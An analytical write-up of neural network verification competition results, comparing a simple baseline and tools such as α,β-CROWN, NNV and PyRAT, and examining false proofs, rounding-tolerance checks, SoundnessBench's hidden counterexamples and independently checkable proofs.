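The next table lists most of the benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved at least one instance, with proofs before the plus sign and counterexamples after it. The last column counts the tools other than SuperSimple that came within 2 percent of the highest number of solved instances.

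| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's proofs relative to α,β-CROWN's | Tools close to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 120 + 29 | 121 + 29 | 99% | 5 |
| CORA | 21 + 126 | 25 + 127 | 84% | 5 |
| Distribution shift | 53 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 83% | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 + 38 | 139 + 47 | 39% | 6 |
| safeNLP | 161 + 662 | 418 + 662 | 39% | 2 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 + 24 | 96 + 24 | 29% | 2 |
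| ml4acopf (power grids) | 17 + 0 | 62 + 6 | 27% | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | 14 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 24% | 9 |
| NN4Sys | 26 + 0 | 194 + 0 | 13% | 1 |
| YOLO | 8 + 0 | 66 + 0 | 12% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 + 33 | 127 + 33 | 0% | 2 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 + 35 | 139 + 38 | 0% | 2 |

MalBeWare no longer separates good tools from simple ones. SuperSimple solved all but one of its 150 instances, more than Vibecheck or PyRAT. The networks have up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, but a single round of bounds proves nearly every true property, so success on MalBeWare is not evidence that a tool can search through many cases on a network of that size.

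The CORA benchmark separates tools poorly for a different reason. Almost all of its 180 instances are either very easy or very hard. SuperSimple, the simplest method, solved 147, and the best tools solved only 152. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck solved the other 28. The time limits average 30 seconds, and longer limits might make some of the hard instances useful for comparing tools.

SuperSimple completed well under half of the proofs on LinearizeNN and ACAS Xu, which makes them look much harder by this measure. But nine tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances, and six came close to the maximum on ACAS Xu. These benchmarks still test whether a tool can split at all, and most competing tools now do this well enough on networks with four or five inputs. A simple baseline's results cannot reveal this saturation, so one also has to count how many full verifiers score at or near the maximum.

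On safeNLP, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters, SuperSimple found every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found, but α,β-CROWN completed 257 more proofs. The tools also still perform differently on NN4Sys, the power grid networks and the two large image benchmarks.

The zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet partly reflect the choice of instances, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed every image that CROWN alone could prove. The lack of a GPU may also have contributed, since SuperSimple had to run on CPUs, which struggle to compute optimised bounds for networks with millions of parameters within 100 seconds. SuperSimple's result on these benchmarks therefore does not show how many proofs require splitting.

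SuperSimple has no results on eight regular benchmarks, including VGGNet16, the vision transformers and the lattice networks. At least some of these gaps probably have technical causes. On the lattice networks, which have two inputs, SobolBox found all 12 counterexamples by sampling and local search, so a working PGD attack should have found some of them. In Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN solved 24 of the 60 instances in less than 100 seconds each in the long runs. During the competition, it found only 11 counterexamples in the whole benchmark, so at least 13 of the 24 properties presumably hold, yet SuperSimple proved none. Running SuperSimple again on a GPU machine would show whether those proofs need splitting or only faster hardware.

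## Whether the answers counted as solved are right

A program that printed "proved" for every property would appear to scale perfectly, because it would answer as quickly for a network with 138 million parameters as for one with 13,000. For most instances in the competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. False proofs are hardest to detect on large and difficult instances, which few other tools can decide.

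### How the organisers settle disagreements

In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote. This works well if the tools make independent mistakes, but some share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so one bug in it could produce two votes for the same wrong answer.

Since 2022, the competition has counted every reported proof of a property as wrong if anyone finds a valid counterexample. If nobody does, it counts them all as correct.

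This rule gives little protection on the vision transformer benchmark, which has no known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2023 Marabou reported every property of this benchmark as proved, but the proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The same caution applies to ACT's 200 proofs in 2026.

### NNV's 190 proofs on CIFAR-100

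In 2025 NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, and α,β-CROWN received credit for showing that 29 were violated. These counts add up to 219, so they cannot both be right. The two tools must have earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 properties.

NNV normally uses star sets, but it also has a method based on conformal prediction for larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. They do not say which benchmarks NNV used it on, but the running times suggest that it did so on CIFAR-100. NNV took between 74.7 and 79.6 seconds on every instance it answered there, which would be expected if it drew a fixed number of random samples each time. A search takes longer on harder instances, and NeuralSAT's times ranged from 9 to 102 seconds.

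In its simplest form, conformal prediction runs the network on n random allowed inputs and records the worst result. The chance that one more random input gives a worse result is at most 1/(n + 1), or one in 10,000 with 9,999 samples. This bound describes typical inputs, so it does not rule out a counterexample, which is usually atypical.

Random changes to an image can move a class score far less than the worst-case changes do. Suppose the score adds up the changes to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each between −ε and ε. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the score by 3,072ε. If each change is instead drawn independently and uniformly at random, the standard deviation of the sum is only 32ε, about one percent of the worst case, so random samples will practically never come near the worst image.

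The organisers' second check of the 2025 results, which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, counted 19 of NNV's CIFAR-100 answers as wrong. The other 171 match the number of instances on which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample. The ten instances NNV left unanswered are the ten on which CORA found a counterexample. So NNV apparently reported a proof on every instance except the ten easiest violations, and was wrong on 19 of the 29 violated properties. Its regular-track total fell from 796.4 to 697.3 points, almost entirely because of this benchmark.

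The 171 unpenalized answers are not proofs either. α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the properties and left the other 71 undecided, and NNV's samples are not enough to determine whether those 71 hold.

NNV's result on the YOLO object detector needs the same caution. NNV received credit for 71 of 72 proofs, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. Neither check produced a penalty, but no tool found a violation on this benchmark that could have contradicted NNV. At least 60 of its answers agree with proofs by α,β-CROWN. The other 11 or fewer may be correct, but if NNV reached them by sampling, they do not show that a verifier can prove those cases.

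### Rounding errors and the validity of a counterexample

The organisers needed two checks because computers round numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Different processors add in different orders, so a network's output can differ slightly between machines.

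Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants in November that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers discovered this while preparing the report, months after the competition. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place depending on which check was used, but the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

It had a much larger effect on the number of wrong answers in the regular track.

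| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Benchmark with the additional ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | none |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | none |

The exact check let 433 more answers escape a penalty, because a counterexample that fails it cannot refute a false proof. Attacks often push inputs to the edge of the allowed range, where rounding can put them slightly outside it, and they may stop as soon as the output barely crosses the limit. Tools still received points for counterexamples that narrowly failed the check. Kaulen and colleagues' list of individual results under the exact check marks as proved the ten instances that CORA violated.

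Some of the penalties were probably for counterexamples that the organisers rejected on instances that really are violated, not for false proofs. Under the exact check, NeuralSAT had four wrong answers on CIFAR-100 and one on TinyImageNet. On each benchmark, adding these to its accepted violations gives the same number of violations as α,β-CROWN found.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. The output of the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, so the property y < 0.5000005 is true. A counterexample would need an output of at least 0.5000005, but a tolerance of 0.000001 lowers that threshold to 0.4999995. The input x = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5, is then accepted as a counterexample.

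This may have happened to PyRAT on MetaRoom, where most pixel ranges are probably tiny. PyRAT ran on a CPU in 2025, and its developers claim that its bounds remain valid despite rounding, which a tool can ensure by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The two disputed properties could be true, with α,β-CROWN's counterexamples passing only because of the tolerance. The published totals are not enough to determine which tool was right.

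For 2026 the organisers separated whether a counterexample earns points from whether it refutes other tools' answers. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime program on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues describe the following rule.

| Input | Output | Tool that found it | Tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the exact limits | violates the property exactly | full points | penalty |
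| within the exact limits | violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | full points | no penalty |
| outside the exact limits | any | penalty | no penalty |

The new rule would protect a correct proof of y < 0.5000005. It still allows contradictory answers to earn points when the only known counterexample is a near miss, and its output tolerance is 100 times the 2025 tolerance. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact mathematical value that most verification methods reason about.

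### SAT ReLU, where a logical formula fixes the answer

The designers of two benchmarks know the correct answers, so a tool's answers can be checked without comparing them with other tools' answers. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 100 logical formulas. Half are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, and half are not. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output, y₁, reaches 1 when every clause of the formula is true. The second, y₂, is positive when any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

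A small formula with two variables and four clauses shows the conversion. The benchmark's own clauses have three terms, but the same idea applies.

| Clause | Neuron | Assignment that makes the neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0) |
| not x₁ or x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ or not x₂ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (0, 1) |
| not x₁ or not x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) |

Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. Each assignment makes one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and y₁ is 0 at all four corners. At (½, ½), all four neurons are 0, so y₁ = 1. But y₂, the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over both variables, is also 1 there, which rules this point out.

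The correct answer is therefore "proved". Removing the first clause changes it to "violated", because (0, 0) then gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. A verifier that omits one neuron or one case can easily give the wrong answer. Rounding matters little here, since 0 and 1 have exact representations and y₁ is far from 1 at every corner that fails a clause.

In 2025 SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers under both checks, while the other six tools gave none. These results support the soundness of the main tools on ReLU networks with up to 35,000 parameters, but provide little evidence about the tools' code for convolution, pooling or attention, which these networks do not contain.

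### SoundnessBench and its hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues built SoundnessBench, first presented under the title *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, to test a wider range of designs. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. Because these aims conflict, the training kept the wrong class only slightly ahead at the chosen inputs and reused attacks from the previous 300 rounds. Without the reused attacks, training produced no hidden counterexamples in the networks they tested.

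Only 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples survived both a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks, and the rest were discarded. On one network, with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a hidden counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026. A cube with a radius of 0.00026 fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed set, so random sampling would not find the counterexample.

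Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, for up to 100 seconds per instance. Three tools reported proofs of properties that were false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs on the 20 instances with average pooling when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, they gave seven and four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave ten false proofs on networks with the tanh function and 19 on the 20 vision transformer instances.

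The pooling errors came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the distance between neighbouring patches equals the patch size. When the two differed, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the bug, and both tools have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors came from its connection to a commercial solver, but the exact cause is still unknown.

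PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but on the average pooling networks they did not prove any of the ordinary properties either, so the absence of false proofs there does not show that the tools are reliable. The same applies to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the vision transformers, where they proved nothing within the time limit.

The test can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the new cases after each split. On four small convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when the share reached 38 to 45 percent, so a tool that discarded a third of the new cases after each split would have passed.

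In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples in the version of SoundnessBench that its own team had submitted. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. Under the exact check, both tools received points for their false proofs, even though every property is false according to the benchmark's description. The check with tolerance penalised all 30 false proofs.

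The cause of these 30 errors is unknown, but they could come from bugs or from rounding near a very narrow violation. α,β-CROWN's team knew how the counterexamples were hidden, which may partly explain its perfect result. This does not make the result less valid, because anyone can check a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues say the organisers will consider using known answers directly in future scoring.

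### Proofs that another program can check

In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to submit a proof for each property they report as true, just as they now submit a counterexample for each violation. A small independent program could then check each proof, so no one would have to trust the tool.

For the two-neuron network and the property y ≤ 0.6, such a proof could list the two cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, with the inequalities that bound y in each. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every allowed x and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the tool chose the split. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

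Large networks make such proofs long. In a simple format, each case stores one number per neuron to record how the tool combined its inequalities. VGGNet16 has 13.6 million neurons, so at four bytes per number, one case would take 54 megabytes and a proof with 1,000 cases would take 54 gigabytes. More compact formats are possible because stable neurons need less information, but a checker would still have to process every case.

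Kaulen and colleagues cite research by members of the Marabou and NeuralSAT teams on producing proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that each of these methods is specific to one verifier and cannot test the others. ACT uses a safeguard that needs less computation and can reveal bugs but not rule them out. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds.

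### Which large-network results have independent support

Without checkable proofs, the best evidence that an answer is right is agreement between tools that share little code. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN use a common library, so their agreement counts for less. The next table therefore compares α,β-CROWN's proofs in 2025 with those of PyRAT, nnenum and CORA, leaving out PyRAT's two disputed proofs on MetaRoom.

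| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | nnenum | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 17 | 13 | 14 | no result |
| cGAN | 68 million | 9 | 9 | 7 | no result |
| TLL | 67 million | 15 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| NN4Sys | 37 million | 194 | 40 | 22 | no result |
| MetaRoom | 7.4 million | 94 | 95 | 50 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 100 | 61 | no result | 0 |
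| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 68 | no result | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 125 | 83 | no result | no result |

The results for networks with few inputs have the strongest support. PyRAT confirmed all nine proofs on the image generators and all 15 on the lattice networks. It ran on a CPU, where its developers say its bounds account for rounding. On the database networks, PyRAT and nnenum together confirmed at most 62 of 194 proofs in 2025. PyRAT proved 163 of the 194 properties in 2026, so the benchmark's high share of solved properties is much better supported. However, PyRAT ran on a GPU that year, and its developers' claim about rounding doesn't cover GPU runs.

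Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers have no support from a separate tool. There is less reason to doubt them than NNV's answers, because α,β-CROWN's method is sound in exact arithmetic and neither check found an error in 2025. But the pooling bug shows that a leading tool can give false proofs for years without anyone noticing if no benchmark exposes them.

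At least 14 of the 17 proofs on VGGNet16 have independent support, because nnenum reached the same answers with star sets. The pooling bug could not have affected them, since this network uses max pooling. The other proofs, at most three, are probably the ones with the most free pixels, which would need the most memory with star sets. If α,β-CROWN proved a property over the whole image, that proof is likely to be among them, so the most impressive result on the competition's largest network may have support from only one tool.
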